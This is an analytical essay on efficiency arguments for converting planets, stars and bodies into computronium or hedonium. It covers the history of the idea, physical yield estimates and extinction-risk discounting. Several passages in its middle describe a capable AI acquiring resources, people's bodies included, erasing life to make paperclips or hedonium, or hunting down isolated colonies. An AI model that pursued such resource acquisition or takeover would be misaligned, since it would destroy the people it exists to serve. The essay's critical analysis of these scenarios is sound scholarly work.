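# Efficiency arguments for converting matter into computation or value, and what they leave out

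## The argument for converting matter, set out in steps

Conversion means rearranging matter, or redirecting energy, to produce as much as possible of one chosen output, such as computation, pleasure or wellbeing. Matter arranged to compute as much as physics allows is called computronium, and matter arranged to produce as much pleasurable experience as possible is called hedonium. Nobody can make either, and perhaps nobody ever will. They matter to ethics because various writers have argued that planets, stars and even living bodies are poor uses of their atoms, and that an advanced civilisation or a very capable machine should take them apart and build something better.

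The argument rests on efficiency. A rock feels no pleasure, and although a human being feels some, most of the atoms in a human body go into bone, gut and muscle. If better engineering could raise value density (the amount of value produced per unit of matter or energy) by a large factor, then leaving things as they are looks like a loss, one that grows with the size of the factor. The boldest version of the conclusion is that we should convert the Earth and everyone on it. Most of the people who contributed parts of the argument did not go nearly that far.

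### The ethical background

Most versions of the argument start from utilitarianism, a family of views on which the right act is the one that most increases overall wellbeing, counting everyone's equally. Utilitarians disagree about what wellbeing is. Classical utilitarians, such as Jeremy Bentham, take it to be pleasure and the absence of pain. This view rests on ethical hedonism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* defines as the claim that only pleasure has value and only pain or displeasure has disvalue. Preference utilitarians count satisfied desires instead. Negative utilitarians give priority to reducing suffering, and they reach quite different conclusions about converting matter.

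The total view compares worlds with different numbers of people by adding up the wellbeing in each and ranking the world with the larger sum higher. It therefore ranks a hundred people with a wellbeing of 1 each, a total of 100, above ten people with a wellbeing of 5 each, a total of 50, even though everyone in the larger population is worse off than anyone in the smaller one. On this view, creating a happy person improves the world, just as helping an existing person does. Replacing a being with a happier one also improves the world, provided the gain in wellbeing is greater than any loss caused by the replacement itself.

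Nobody knows whether large-scale conversion is possible, so its advocates rely on expected value. They multiply the value of each possible result by its probability, then add the products. A 1% chance of a good worth 10,000 has an expected value of 100, which is more than a guaranteed good worth 50. A large enough prize can therefore decide the choice even when the chance of getting it is small.

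The remaining idea, opportunity cost, comes from economics. It is what someone gives up by not putting a resource to its best alternative use. The owner of an empty shop gives up the rent it could have earned, even though no money leaves her account. By this reasoning, every star whose light goes unused has an ongoing opportunity cost, because its energy could have been put to use.

### Five premises

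The argument for conversion then needs five premises, and each can fail in its own way.

1. Rearranged matter would yield far more of some output than it yields now. This is false if physical limits, or the cost of doing the rearranging, leave only a small gain.
2. That output is what has value. This is false if the output is only one good among several, or if it has no value of its own.
3. More of the output is always better, copies included. This is false if an extra instance adds less when many others like it already exist.
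4. Conversion destroys nothing of comparable weight. This is false if existing things have enough value as the particular things they are, which an equally good replacement would not carry over.
5. An agent ought to bring about the best outcome, and without delay. This is false if there are things nobody may do to others without their consent, however good the result, or if it would be wiser to wait before doing something irreversible.

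The first four premises are about outcomes, and together they imply that the world would be better after conversion than before it. Premise 5 adds that the conversion should therefore be carried out. Someone could accept the first four and still reject premise 5, much as one can agree that a stranger would make better use of a house without agreeing that the stranger may take it.

The argument also works only if "output" means the same thing in every premise. The physical case for a huge gain is usually about computation. Few people think that computation is good in itself, so connecting it with wellbeing requires the further assumption that a computer running the right program would have experiences. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can, makes this assumption explicit. Whatever matters morally about a brain,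 including consciousness, has to depend on how the brain functions and not on what it is made of. The philosopher David Pearce rejects this. He maintains in an interview that digital computers cannot support unified minds with pleasure and pain (Pearce and Joy, 2025, in *The Hedonistic Imperative*). If he is right, a planet of computronium could run flawlessly and contain no pleasure. Premise 1 would then be true of computation and premise 2 of pleasure, so the conclusion would not follow.

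For a classical utilitarian who accepts the total view, premise 4 needs hardly any separate defence, because they count every loss as a loss of wellbeing and weigh it in the same sum as the gains. If the gains are large enough, the total rises no matter who has died. Only someone who recognises a value outside that total, or a limit on how agents may increase it, has to reconsider premise 4 or 5. This is why the argument can seem nearly irresistible to some readers and absurd to others who agree with them about the physics.

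### Where the argument came from

The complaint about waste is older than the terms now used to make it. In 1929 the British scientist J. D. Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, observed that even if people used all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, they would be wasting all but one part in two billion of the Sun's output. He imagined colonies in hollow globes built from asteroids and pieces of Saturn's rings, and expected that people would one day turn stars into "efficient heat engines". But he did not propose breaking up the Earth. He thought that once the globes could feed themselves, the Earth could return to a more natural state, for the benefit of anyone who preferred primitive nature.

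Wiktionary's *computronium* traces the word to the Science News article *Computronium* (1990), in which the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli applied it to CAM-8, a machine for simulating physical systems. He meant only a flexible "element" that could imitate all the others. Two years later his colleague Norman Margolus gave the word its present sense when he asked whether engineers could refine the computing power latent in physics into a pure substance. When someone on a mailing list asked Eugene Leitl whether he had coined the term, Leitl (1998) answered with a passage from Margolus. In *Computronium*, the programmer Robert Bradbury (2002) wrongly credited the word to the nanotechnology writer Robert Freitas and dated it to May 1999, after these earlier uses. Bradbury also pointed out that the best hardware depends on the problem, so computronium would always be semi-optimised for a particular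 task, and its owners would keep rebuilding it as their questions changed. A complete definition of "as much computation as physics allows" therefore has to include which computation is wanted.

The ethical dispute was already under way in July 1999 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for transhumanists (people who hope to use technology to go beyond human biology). In a thread on whether to enhance human intelligence or build an artificial one, a member writing as den Otter thought it reckless to build a superintelligence and hope that it would be kind "instead of using our atoms for something more useful". A member posting as Paul (1999), in *IA vs. AI*, agreed, and raised an objection that is still central to the subject. He asked why anyone should give up the benefits of diversity, and of unique informational structures such as people, merely to get more raw material for computronium.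 Leitl replied that the atoms of Paul's body "could crank a lot more of diversity much more quickly" if something rearranged them properly. He called this the rational agenda, if the entity doing the devouring was rational. Both messages are preserved in a reply of 30 July, Bradbury (1999), in *Re: IA vs. AI*. Bradbury accepted the point about atoms but doubted that a rational entity would bother.

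Leitl's answer is half right, because it deals with Paul's point about diversity but not his point about uniqueness. If what matters is the amount of variety in the world, then a device that generates more variety than a human body is a better use of the atoms, and Paul's objection becomes a reason for conversion. But a thousand new and different minds would not include Paul, so they would not compensate someone who cares about him in particular. Leitl's reply works only if we accept premise 4, which he did not defend.

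Four years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gave the complaint about waste its best-known form. He wrote that suns are heating empty rooms, and that energy an advanced civilisation could have used to sustain worthwhile lives is running down black holes. He treated delay in settling space as an opportunity cost, which he put at over ten trillion potential lives a second even on his most cautious estimate. He also showed that little of this depends on hedonism. A person who values noble character, meaningful relationships or the appreciation of beauty should be just as troubled, so long as those goods are aggregative, meaning that one more instance counts as much however many already exist. Bostrom allowed that diversity might be an exception, but held that his conclusion would survive if some significant part of the good were still aggregative enough.

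After laying out the case for speed, Bostrom argued that the same reasoning tells a utilitarian to put safety first, because a catastrophe that ended the whole enterprise would lose far more value than a delay. He never proposed converting the Earth. His cautious estimate assumes ordinary biological humans living around other stars, and his figure for simulated lives measures what delay would lose. People sometimes miscite the paper as a call to hurry or a licence for conversion. It provides material for premises 1 and 3, but it counts against the "without delay" in premise 5.

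The terms "utilitronium" and "hedonium" came later. A wiki page on LessWrong (2010), a site for discussing rationality and artificial intelligence, defined utilitronium as matter optimised for maximum utility, however a given agent defines utility. For an agent that wants only paperclips, that means paperclips, while for a classical utilitarian it is probably computronium running minds in the most intense pleasure possible. "Hedonium" refers only to the pleasure version. EA Forum's *Hedonium* credits the term to a 2012 essay by the researcher Carl Shulman, who asked whether pain and pleasure are equally energy-efficient and coined "dolorium" for the painful counterpart. A technique that produces one experience efficiently could presumably produce its opposite too, so the technology is not necessarily good in itself.

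The wiki definition also contains an objection to premise 2. According to the Alignment Forum's version of the entry, no uniform arrangement of matter is best for complex values. So no single "-onium" would be best for someone who cares about friendship, discovery and music as well as pleasure.

Pearce (2019) drew the starkest conclusion from these ideas in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, writing that the classical utilitarian "seems ethically committed" to turning all accessible matter and energy into utilitronium, including human and nonhuman animals. The "shockwave" is the front of self-replicating probes that would spread utilitronium outward at close to the speed of light. Pearce is a negative utilitarian and presents the shockwave as an objection to the classical view. He told Joy that his own ethics would not oblige a superintelligence to obliterate a blissful civilisation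 in order to create more bliss. Whether classical utilitarians are really committed to the shockwave depends on premise 1 and on the practical side of premise 5. Pearce thinks that for the foreseeable future even a strict classical utilitarian should work for richer, more varied happiness.

Some people sincerely advocate a hedonium shockwave. The forum post *Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area* calls it the best possible outcome for intelligent life and raises the question of how people today could make it more likely. The post still proposes leaving alone every solar system that contains life, partly to calm fears and partly as a hedge in case existence has some point beyond pleasure.

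### What agents should do and what they would do

The claim that a sufficiently capable agent would convert matter is separate from the claim that it should, though the two often appear together. The prediction starts from the observation that matter and energy help with almost any goal. An agent that wants to prove theorems can use more computers, and one that wants to protect a single statue can use more walls and guards. Such an agent has a reason to keep acquiring resources, including people's bodies and homes, unless its goals include a reason to stop or other agents prevent it.

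The prediction does not depend on the goal being good. Pearce (2020), in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, describes the standard illustration, a machine that turns the accessible universe into paperclips and erases life on Earth in the process. This illustration relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final aim. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, gives an example closer to the present argument, an artificial intelligence whose final goal is hedonism. It makes computronium, runs euphoric digital minds on it, and then saves resources by removing memory, language and perception wherever pleasure doesn't require them. Bostrom predicts what such a machine would do but does not recommend it in this passage.

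The forecast has had critics from the start. Den Otter told the Extropians that a superintelligence would bring everything under its control because competitors threaten its hold on resources. In *Re: IA vs. AI*, Max More (1999), then president of the Extropy Institute, replied that this treats the world as a zero-sum game. He thought that even very powerful beings could gain from trade and cooperation, and that more intelligent people would mean more partners. He conceded that some superintelligences might still want to wipe people out, but his reply weakens the claim that they inevitably would.

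Neither claim supports the other. If machines would convert the Earth, we have a reason to be careful about building them, but no evidence that the result would be good, and conversion might never happen even if it would be good. Leitl's phrase "the rational agenda" blurs the two claims. In one sense, an agent is rational if it pursues its goals efficiently, whatever they are, so a perfectly efficient paperclip maker is rational in that sense. Showing that people ought to welcome conversion, or bring it about themselves, requires premises 2 to 5, and an agent's efficiency in pursuing its goals doesn't establish any of them.

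### Three cases

The word "conversion" covers projects that have little in common morally, so it helps to hold three of them apart.

In the starlight case, a civilisation collects light that would otherwise have passed into empty space and uses it to run whatever it values. No living thing was using this light, and its waste troubled Bernal and Bostrom. The collectors need material, and building enough of them to surround a star might use up a planet, so the case is clearest when they need only a small part of the rubble already in orbit.

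The lifeless planet case goes further, because the civilisation dismantles a whole world on which nothing lives. Pearce suggests that most people would not mind if someone turned an anonymous rock on the far side of the Moon into utilitronium, and he is probably right. But a planet has a landscape and a history, and studying it might answer questions nobody has yet thought to ask. Indifference to losing one rock does not settle whether losing a planet would matter.

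In the Earth case, the civilisation or machine converts the inhabited Earth, including its people, animals and everything they have made. Leitl's answer to Paul extends to this case, as does the commitment Pearce ascribes to classical utilitarians. Pearce also sketches a compromise in which the shockwave starts outside the biosphere and leaves an island of ordinary, if much happier, minds.

A kilogram of iron is equally useful to an engineer whether it comes from the Earth or a dead planet, so premises 1 to 3 apply equally to both. The moral difference comes in at premises 4 and 5, which concern what the project would destroy and who could object to it. The physical question of how much converting the Earth would add needs to be settled first. A civilisation able to convert the Earth could presumably use starlight and dead planets first, so it would gain only what one more planet adds to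 those.

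## Estimating what the matter would yield, in total and at the margin

Premise 1 is that matter would yield far more of some output if it were rearranged. It is the easiest of the five premises to put numbers on, and the best-known numbers come from Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste". Some of them rest on astronomy and others on guesswork, so this section goes through them one at a time.

### Bostrom's calculation

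Bostrom estimates how many human minds computers could simulate using the energy of the stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups and clusters that includes the Milky Way.

- The region has about 10¹³ stars, and a computer drawing on one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second. Multiplying gives 10⁵⁵ operations per second.
- Simulating one human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second. Dividing gives 10³⁸ minds running at once, or 10³⁸ lives per century if a life lasts a hundred years.
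- A century has about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds, so leaving the region unsettled costs roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

Bostrom's cautious figure of over ten trillion lives per second comes from repeating the calculation for people with ordinary bodies. If each star could support 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could hold 10²³. The two versions differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, but Bostrom argues that the exact numbers don't matter so long as they are huge. He also mentions a much larger estimate, based on the rate at which entropy increases, but sets it aside because it assumes that somebody could put all the lost entropy to productive use.

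The star count comes from astronomy and is probably right to within a factor of ten or so. The figure of 10⁴² operations per second is more speculative. Bostrom took it from a manuscript by Bradbury about computers that would surround a star, built with molecular machinery that nobody has made. When a reader praised an early version in December 1999, Bradbury warned him that it was "more a collection of notes" than a formal presentation. The figure of 10¹⁷ operations per second for each mind is a guess, because nobody knows which of a brain's processes a simulation would have to reproduce. If a mind needs 10²⁰ operations per second, the estimated number of lives falls a thousandfold. Bostrom simply assumes 10¹⁰ people per star, which amounts to giving every star another Earth with about the population ours has now.

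The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If that power runs 10⁴² operations per second, and a mind takes 10¹⁷ of them, then each star supports 10²⁵ minds and each mind uses about 38 watts. A human brain uses about 20, so Bostrom's simulated people are, if anything, slightly worse than we are at turning energy into thought. The larger population comes from capturing more of the Sun's light and using more of it to run minds. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of that light, or about 22 million watts for each of its eight billion people, and most of this warms rock and water. Catching the rest of the Sun's light multiplies the possible population by about two billion, and delivering the energy straight to minds, without an ecosystem in between, multiplies it by another half a million or so. The calculation doesn't support the claim that a brain is a poor use of its atoms, because it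 assumes no improvement on the brain's use of energy.

### The cost of erasing a bit

To estimate whether a better machine could do much more than 10⁴² operations per second with the same starlight, people usually start from a result that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Erasing a bit means setting it to a fixed value, say 0, whatever it was before, so two possible states become one. To compensate, the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At temperature T, this means releasing at least kT ln 2 of heat, which is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at 300 K, roughly room temperature. Experiments have confirmed the principle, as *The Shared Prosperity Internet* (2026), a paper on future communication networks, points out.

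Dividing the Sun's output by this minimum energy per erasure gives about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures per second, the maximum for a 300 K computer that uses all the Sun's light. This is about 130,000 times Bradbury's 10⁴², but the real gap is smaller because a single operation on a long number usually erases many bits. Still, Bostrom's estimate is well below the thermodynamic limit, and he was fair to call it conservative in that respect.

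The figure of 10⁴⁷ is best read as a bound on one kind of computer at one temperature. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and his colleague Charles Bennett showed that logic itself needs no minimum dissipation. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) gives this as one of several cases in which physicists have moved a supposed limit by orders of magnitude. A computer that never erased anything could in principle run its steps backwards and recover the energy. But real machines make errors, and correcting an error means discarding information. According to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), quantum mechanics also limits how quickly a system can carry out even one basic logical operation, regardless of heat.

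The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature. The astronomer Michael Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, points out that a machine working near this bound could perform thirty times as many erasures per joule at 10 K as at 300 K. He therefore expects old, energy-hungry civilisations to compute far from their stars, where cooling takes no extra energy. (They might also wait for the universe to get colder, though physicists dispute whether that would gain them anything.) But a surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so colder machines need much larger radiators. By Garrett's figures, a watt of waste heat needs about a thousandth of a square metre of radiator at 300 K and 425 square metres at 12 K. Radiating the Sun's whole output at 12 K would take about 27 times the mass of the Earth, even with panels weighing only a gram per square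 metre. Garrett instead proposes sparse swarms, built from the icy debris at the edge of a planetary system, that use a tiny fraction of a star's light.

### Dyson spheres and nested shells

A Dyson sphere is a swarm of collectors around a star that captures most or all of its light. The physicist Freeman Dyson described the idea in 1960 as something astronomers might look for. Bradbury's version, the Matrioshka brain, is a computer made of several such shells nested like Russian dolls, with each outer shell running on the waste heat of the one inside it.

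Heat is the reason for spreading the machine out. In the 1990s transhumanists often discussed "Jupiter brains", solid computers the size of a giant planet. Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, objected that an object of that size could not use all the power of a star without melting. To radiate away the Sun's output, a ball as big as Jupiter would need a surface at about 18,000 K, three times as hot as the surface of the Sun. This counts against the simple view that the best use of a planet is to make every gram of it compute in place, because a planet's worth of computronium left in a lump could run on only a tiny fraction of the Sun's light.

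Whether nesting the shells helps is a separate matter. The astronomer Jason Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, worked out how much computation a sphere could do at the Landauer limit. If L is the star's luminosity, T* its surface temperature and T the temperature of the shell, the maximum number of erasures per second is

(4/3) × (L / k ln 2) × (1/T − 1/T*).

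The 4/3 appears because radiation carries away slightly more entropy than the simple division by kT ln 2 allows for. If a second shell is placed inside the first, at a higher temperature T₁, it contributes a term (1/T₁ − 1/T*), and the outer shell, which now runs on the inner one's waste heat, contributes (1/T − 1/T₁). T₁ cancels in the sum, so two shells, or any larger number, do exactly as much computing as the outer one alone. If the engines fall short of ideal efficiency, as real ones would, inner shells reduce the total.

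So a Matrioshka brain is a poor design for a perfect computer, but it may be a reasonable one for an imperfect computer such as Bradbury's. When a machine uses far more than the minimum energy for each operation, cooling it does not reduce that amount. How much it can compute then depends on how many times it can reuse the same energy before the heat escapes. For such a machine, Wright finds that five shells, at temperatures from 1,000 K down to 10 K, could extract useful work equal to about 3.6 times the star's output. An infinite number of shells over the same range would reach only 5.4 times.

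### What each further planet adds

The estimates so far are totals for what a star could run if a civilisation used it fully. An agent deciding whether to dismantle a particular planet needs to know the marginal yield, which is how much that planet would add to what the agent already has. The marginal yield can be tiny even when the total is enormous.

Bradbury made this distinction in the 1999 message about Paul's atoms. He estimated that the Sun's full output was about 10¹³ times the power humanity then used, and he thought that dismantling a single planet would supply enough material to collect it. He expected nanotechnology to increase computing density by a factor of 10⁸. Dismantling most of the other planets would then add a factor of only 3 or 4. Bradbury multiplied the two large factors to get an overall gain of 10²¹, which is questionable because packing more computation into a given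 volume helps only if there is power to run it. The factor of 3 or 4 holds up well. It is close to what Wright later calculated for five shells, although Bradbury's message supported it only by citing the diminishing returns of extra layers.

Wright's formula also shows why returns diminish. Once a shell catches all the light, extra material only makes it bigger and therefore cooler. The temperature of a complete shell falls with the square root of its radius, while its mass grows with the square of the radius. The temperature therefore falls with the fourth root of the mass, and the amount of computation rises with the fourth root of the mass. Doubling the mass adds about 20% to the computation, and doubling the computation takes sixteen times as much mass. Wright also finds that extra material adds little per gram once a swarm uses about a tenth of the starlight. Garrett accepts the scaling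 but doubts that mass would limit an old civilisation, since energy might be scarcer. If he is right, extra matter is worth having for longer, but the civilisation would look for it among comets and other debris far from the star.

NASA's *Planetary Fact Sheet* gives the figures needed to apply this to the solar system. The Earth is 12,756 km across and 149.6 million km from the Sun, so it receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. Its mass is 5.97 × 10²⁴ kg, which is about 0.22% of the combined mass of the eight planets; Jupiter accounts for 71%.

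Mercury is the smallest of the eight planets, with about one eighteenth of the Earth's mass. Spread over a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit, it would provide 1.2 kg for each square metre, about the weight of aluminium sheet less than half a millimetre thick. If collectors can weigh that little, Mercury alone would provide enough material to catch all the Sun's light. Catching only part of the light would not require a planet, since a tenth of the asteroid belt, spread equally thinly at the same distance, would catch nearly two million times as much light as falls on the Earth.

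Suppose that a civilisation works through the material in that order. Wright's rule then gives roughly the following gains.

| Step | Case | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Build collectors from a tenth of the asteroid belt | Starlight | Nearly two million times the light that reaches the Earth |
| Dismantle Mercury | Lifeless planet | About 1,200 times more light, which is all the Sun has |
| Dismantle the other lifeless planets | Lifeless planet | Two to ten times more computation from the same light |
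| Dismantle the Earth | Earth | Between 0.06% and 19% more computation |

The ranges in the last two rows depend on whether a civilisation can use the giant planets. Jupiter and Saturn are mostly hydrogen and helium, which may be poor building materials. If all of the giants are usable, the Earth adds 0.22% to the supply of matter and raises the output by about 0.06%. If only the rocky planets are usable, the Earth makes up half of the supply and raises the output by about 19%. The true figure is probably closer to the low end, because Uranus and Neptune contain many Earth masses of heavier elements such as carbon and oxygen.

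Average yield per kilogram hides how little a further planet would add. Dividing the Sun's whole output by the mass of Mercury gives an impressive number of watts per kilogram. Applying that number to the Earth, which has eighteen times the mass, implies an output of eighteen Suns, when there is only one Sun to draw on. Ranked by average yield, the Earth is the best target among the rocky planets because it is the heaviest, but at the margin it is the last thing anyone would need. The case for using starlight keeps nearly all of its appeal at the margin, and so does the case for converting a lifeless planet, as long as it is the first planet converted.

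The same correction applies to Leitl's remark that Paul's atoms could do far more if something rearranged them. Suppose that a computer with the mass of the Earth runs the 10²⁵ minds that Bostrom's figures allow per star. It would run an average of 1.7 minds per kilogram, or more than a hundred for the mass of a 70 kg man. At the margin, his 70 kg would add less than one mind if the giant planets were already in use, and between ten and twenty if only the rocky planets were available. These figures are rough because Wright's rule describes ideal machines and Bostrom's minds run on much less efficient ones. But they show that the average yield is a poor guide to whether to take apart any particular person.

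Bradbury mentioned long-term memory as another use for matter, besides catching light and getting rid of heat, though he wasn't sure that anyone would need so much of it. In 2002 the futurist Anders Sandberg, in an exchange with Bradbury, calculated when matter is worth more as memory than as fuel. He assumed that a civilisation at 3 K could turn mass entirely into energy and store 10²⁴ bits per kilogram, about what molecules might manage. It would then do best to burn about three parts in 10¹⁶ of its matter and use the rest to store the results. If memory is the limit, output rises in proportion to mass rather than to its fourth root. The Earth's contribution would then be its share of the usable material, which is 0.22% if all the planets count and about half if only the rocky ones do. The case for converting the Earth is therefore strongest if the giant planets are useless and the minds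 in question need whole planets to store their memories.

If the converted planets run 10²⁵ minds, then 0.06% of them is 6 × 10²¹, or several hundred billion for every person now alive. Someone who holds the total view, and so simply adds up wellbeing, will still want the Earth converted in the end if they accept the premises about what has value. The marginal figures do change the order of work and how much is at stake. Nearly all of the extra minds would come from the rock beneath us, since the combined bodies of eight billion people weigh about a ten-trillionth as much as the planet. The sunlight that keeps the biosphere alive is less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Bradbury thought a machine would be more likely to remove the Earth for blocking its communication lasers than for its material. He thought the Earth would be saved because nostalgic attachment to it would outweigh the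 trouble of bouncing the beams around it, but he added that he couldn't promise this.

### Allowing for extinction

A converted star system produces something only while somebody keeps it running, so its expected yield depends on how long its civilisation lasts. Suppose the risk of extinction is r in every century. The chance of surviving one century is then 1 − r, of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding these up gives the expected number of full centuries still to come, (1 − r)/r. This is 99 when r is 1% (100 if we count the century in which extinction occurs) and 4 when r is 20%.

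The philosopher David Thorstad used this reasoning against some of the largest estimates in the field in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill had considered a future in which the Milky Way supports 10²⁵ lives per century for 10¹¹ centuries, or 10³⁶ lives in total. Thorstad calculates that the expected total is 10²⁷ lives if the existential risk is a constant 1% per century, and 4 × 10²⁵ if it is 20%. These totals are lower by a factor of a billion or more for the same galaxy, because the original estimate implicitly assumed that no existential catastrophe would occur for ten trillion years.

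A constant risk reduces the expected yield from Bostrom's supercluster even more. The Virgo Cluster, near the middle of it, is more than fifty million light-years away, so a ship travelling at almost the speed of light would take more than 500,000 centuries to arrive. At a risk of 1% per century, a civilisation's chance of lasting that long is less than 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰. His figure of 10²⁹ lives per second applies only once people have settled the region, so multiplying it by the age of the universe doesn't give the value of conversion.

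Thorstad also objects that these estimates equate the number of people a region could support with the number it will support. Demographers expect the world's population to peak this century and then fall, and one projection he cites puts the number of people still to be born at only twenty to thirty billion. This is a good objection to forecasts of human settlement, but it has less force against the argument for conversion, which is about an agent that fills its territory on purpose. Thorstad makes a similar point about digital minds, which somebody could program to value expansion.

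Nobody knows how high the risk is. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, the *Stern Review*, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed 0.1% per year, which leaves about a 90% chance of surviving a century. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity could expect to last about ten more centuries. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad grants that the estimate changes greatly if the danger is temporary. How much it changes depends on how soon the risk falls and how far. By his formula, if the risk is 20% per century for the next two centuries and 0.01% per century after that, the expected future is about 6,400 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries instead, the expected future is only about four centuries, because a civilisation would be very unlikely to survive that period.

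The most common reason for expecting the risk to fall is that people will settle other worlds. If ten colonies each have a 1% chance of dying out in a given century, and their fates are independent, the chance that all ten die out in the same century is 1 in 10²⁰. Thorstad answers that their fates would not be independent. Distance protects against asteroids and volcanoes, but Toby Ord, the philosopher whose estimates Thorstad uses, puts all natural risks together at 1 in 10,000 per century and the total risk at 1 in 6. Most of the danger comes from things people make, such as engineered diseases and misaligned artificial intelligence, and Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from either. Settlements light-years apart might be safer, but they are many millennia in the future, and civilisation has to survive until then.

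*Space settlement and the time of perils*, a reply on the EA Forum, concedes that most colonies might stay vulnerable but argues that some would not. Some people would leave Earth to get away from everyone else, for religious or moral reasons or out of fear, and would refuse all contact, so nobody in their colonies would receive a hostile program. If only a few colonies held out, the future could still be very large. Commenters were less sure. One pointed out that a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in ten years, and that a machine trying to use all matter for computing would have the same reason to take an isolated colony as to take Earth. Another argued that more colonies mean more chances for someone to invent a weapon that destroys them all.

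The disagreement is about shared risk. With enough colonies, the chance that independent dangers destroy them all almost vanishes, but the chance of a danger that strikes all of them at once stays the same. A shared risk of 0.1% per century limits the expected future to about a thousand centuries, even with a million colonies. The reply therefore works only if some colonies are beyond the reach of anything that could happen to the rest. I think the isolated settlements are a fair answer to pandemics but a weak one to a machine that searches for them.

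*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* offers a different reply, which does not depend on what settlements can do. It argues that Thorstad's small totals follow only if we are almost certain that the risk will never fall to nearly zero. If someone is 99% sure of a constant 1% risk per century and gives the remaining 1% to a future that lasts 10¹¹ centuries, the likely scenario adds about a hundred centuries to the expectation and the unlikely one adds a billion. The arithmetic is correct, so Thorstad has not shown that the expected yield is small. But almost all of that yield comes from a scenario that even its defender thinks is unlikely, and nobody knows how to check its probability.

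Whatever the right value of r, expected output in the Earth case is the output per century multiplied by the expected number of centuries. If dismantling the Earth raises the first by 0.06%, it increases expected output only if it lowers the second by a smaller percentage. Starting from a constant risk of 1% per century, an increase to 1.0006% would cancel the gain. On the assumption most generous to conversion, where only the rocky planets are usable and the gain is 19%, the risk would have to rise to 1.2% to cancel it. Dismantling the one planet known to support life without help, against the likely resistance of the people on it, could easily add more risk than that. The starlight case avoids this problem because it multiplies the available energy by millions and leaves the Earth in place.

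## Choosing the output to be maximised: computation, pleasure or wellbeing

The yields in the last section came out in operations per second or in numbers of minds, and neither is an amount of value. For someone who thinks that wellbeing is what matters, the quantity to maximise is a product:

wellbeing per joule = operations per joule × wellbeing per operation.

The value obtained from a given amount of matter is the amount of computation it supports multiplied by the average value of each unit of computation. Physics limits the amount of computation. Its value depends on whether the computation has a subject who can benefit from it, and on what counts as a benefit. If the average value is zero, more computation adds no value.

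Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, considers measuring future digital populations by counting basic operations. This avoids deciding where one artificial individual ends and the next begins, but someone still has to interpret the totals. Shiller adds that theories of wellbeing can disagree about the same future. If digital minds had strong desires but hardly any experiences, a preference utilitarian might count billions of beneficiaries where a hedonist counted almost none. Objective list theories could give a third answer, because they hold that things such as knowledge, friendship and achievement make a life go well partly independently of how the person feels about them.

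### Nine routes to more wellbeing

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, make the fullest case that wellbeing per unit of resource could rise far above the human level. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own wellbeing. The philosopher Robert Nozick used a more pejorative term, "utility monster", for such a being. Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways digital minds might become super-beneficiaries.

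Three of the routes should work on almost any theory of wellbeing. One is fast copying. Anyone with enough hardware can duplicate software exactly, so a digital population could grow as much in years as a human population does in centuries. But the forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that increasing the number of minds doesn't make them more efficient. A million digital minds that each use as much energy as a person produce no more wellbeing per joule than a million people do.

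Reducing the energy each mind needs does raise the yield. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, a 120-fold improvement. According to the forum post, they barely argue that digital minds will take fewer resources to run, but a rough check makes the figure look reasonable. Humanity uses about 2,400 watts per person, counting all fuel and electricity, and a 120th of that is 20 watts, the power of a human brain. The saving comes from not needing houses, cars and farms.

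The third general route is subjective speed. Electronic components switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. This would greatly benefit that mind but would not save energy. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that running the same computation in half the time produces the same amount of experience, so a mind running a thousand times faster performs a thousand times as many operations per second. The route also assumes that subjective time is what counts, which the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *Welfare and felt duration*, treats as an open question. If clock time counted instead, an efficient designer would run happy minds as slowly as possible, because each hour of happiness would take fewer operations.

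The next two routes assume that pleasure is good. Evolution limits human pleasure through hunger, boredom and tolerance, and a designer could leave those limits out so that a mind spent more of its time enjoying itself. A designer might also make the pleasures stronger. Shulman and Bostrom observe that an animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, while no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, and engineered minds could have pleasures as intense as those pains. The forum post's author doubts that maximum intensity can differ between minds, since nobody has a good way to compare one mind's pleasure with another's.

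On preference theories of wellbeing, a designer could produce wellbeing by building minds with desires that are trivially easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom's example is a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. Such a mind might not need to be conscious if a preference is just whatever best explains how a goal-directed system behaves. Some preference theorists would exclude this desire as unreasonable, but a designer could probably replace it with an easily satisfied desire for friendship or discovery in a virtual world.

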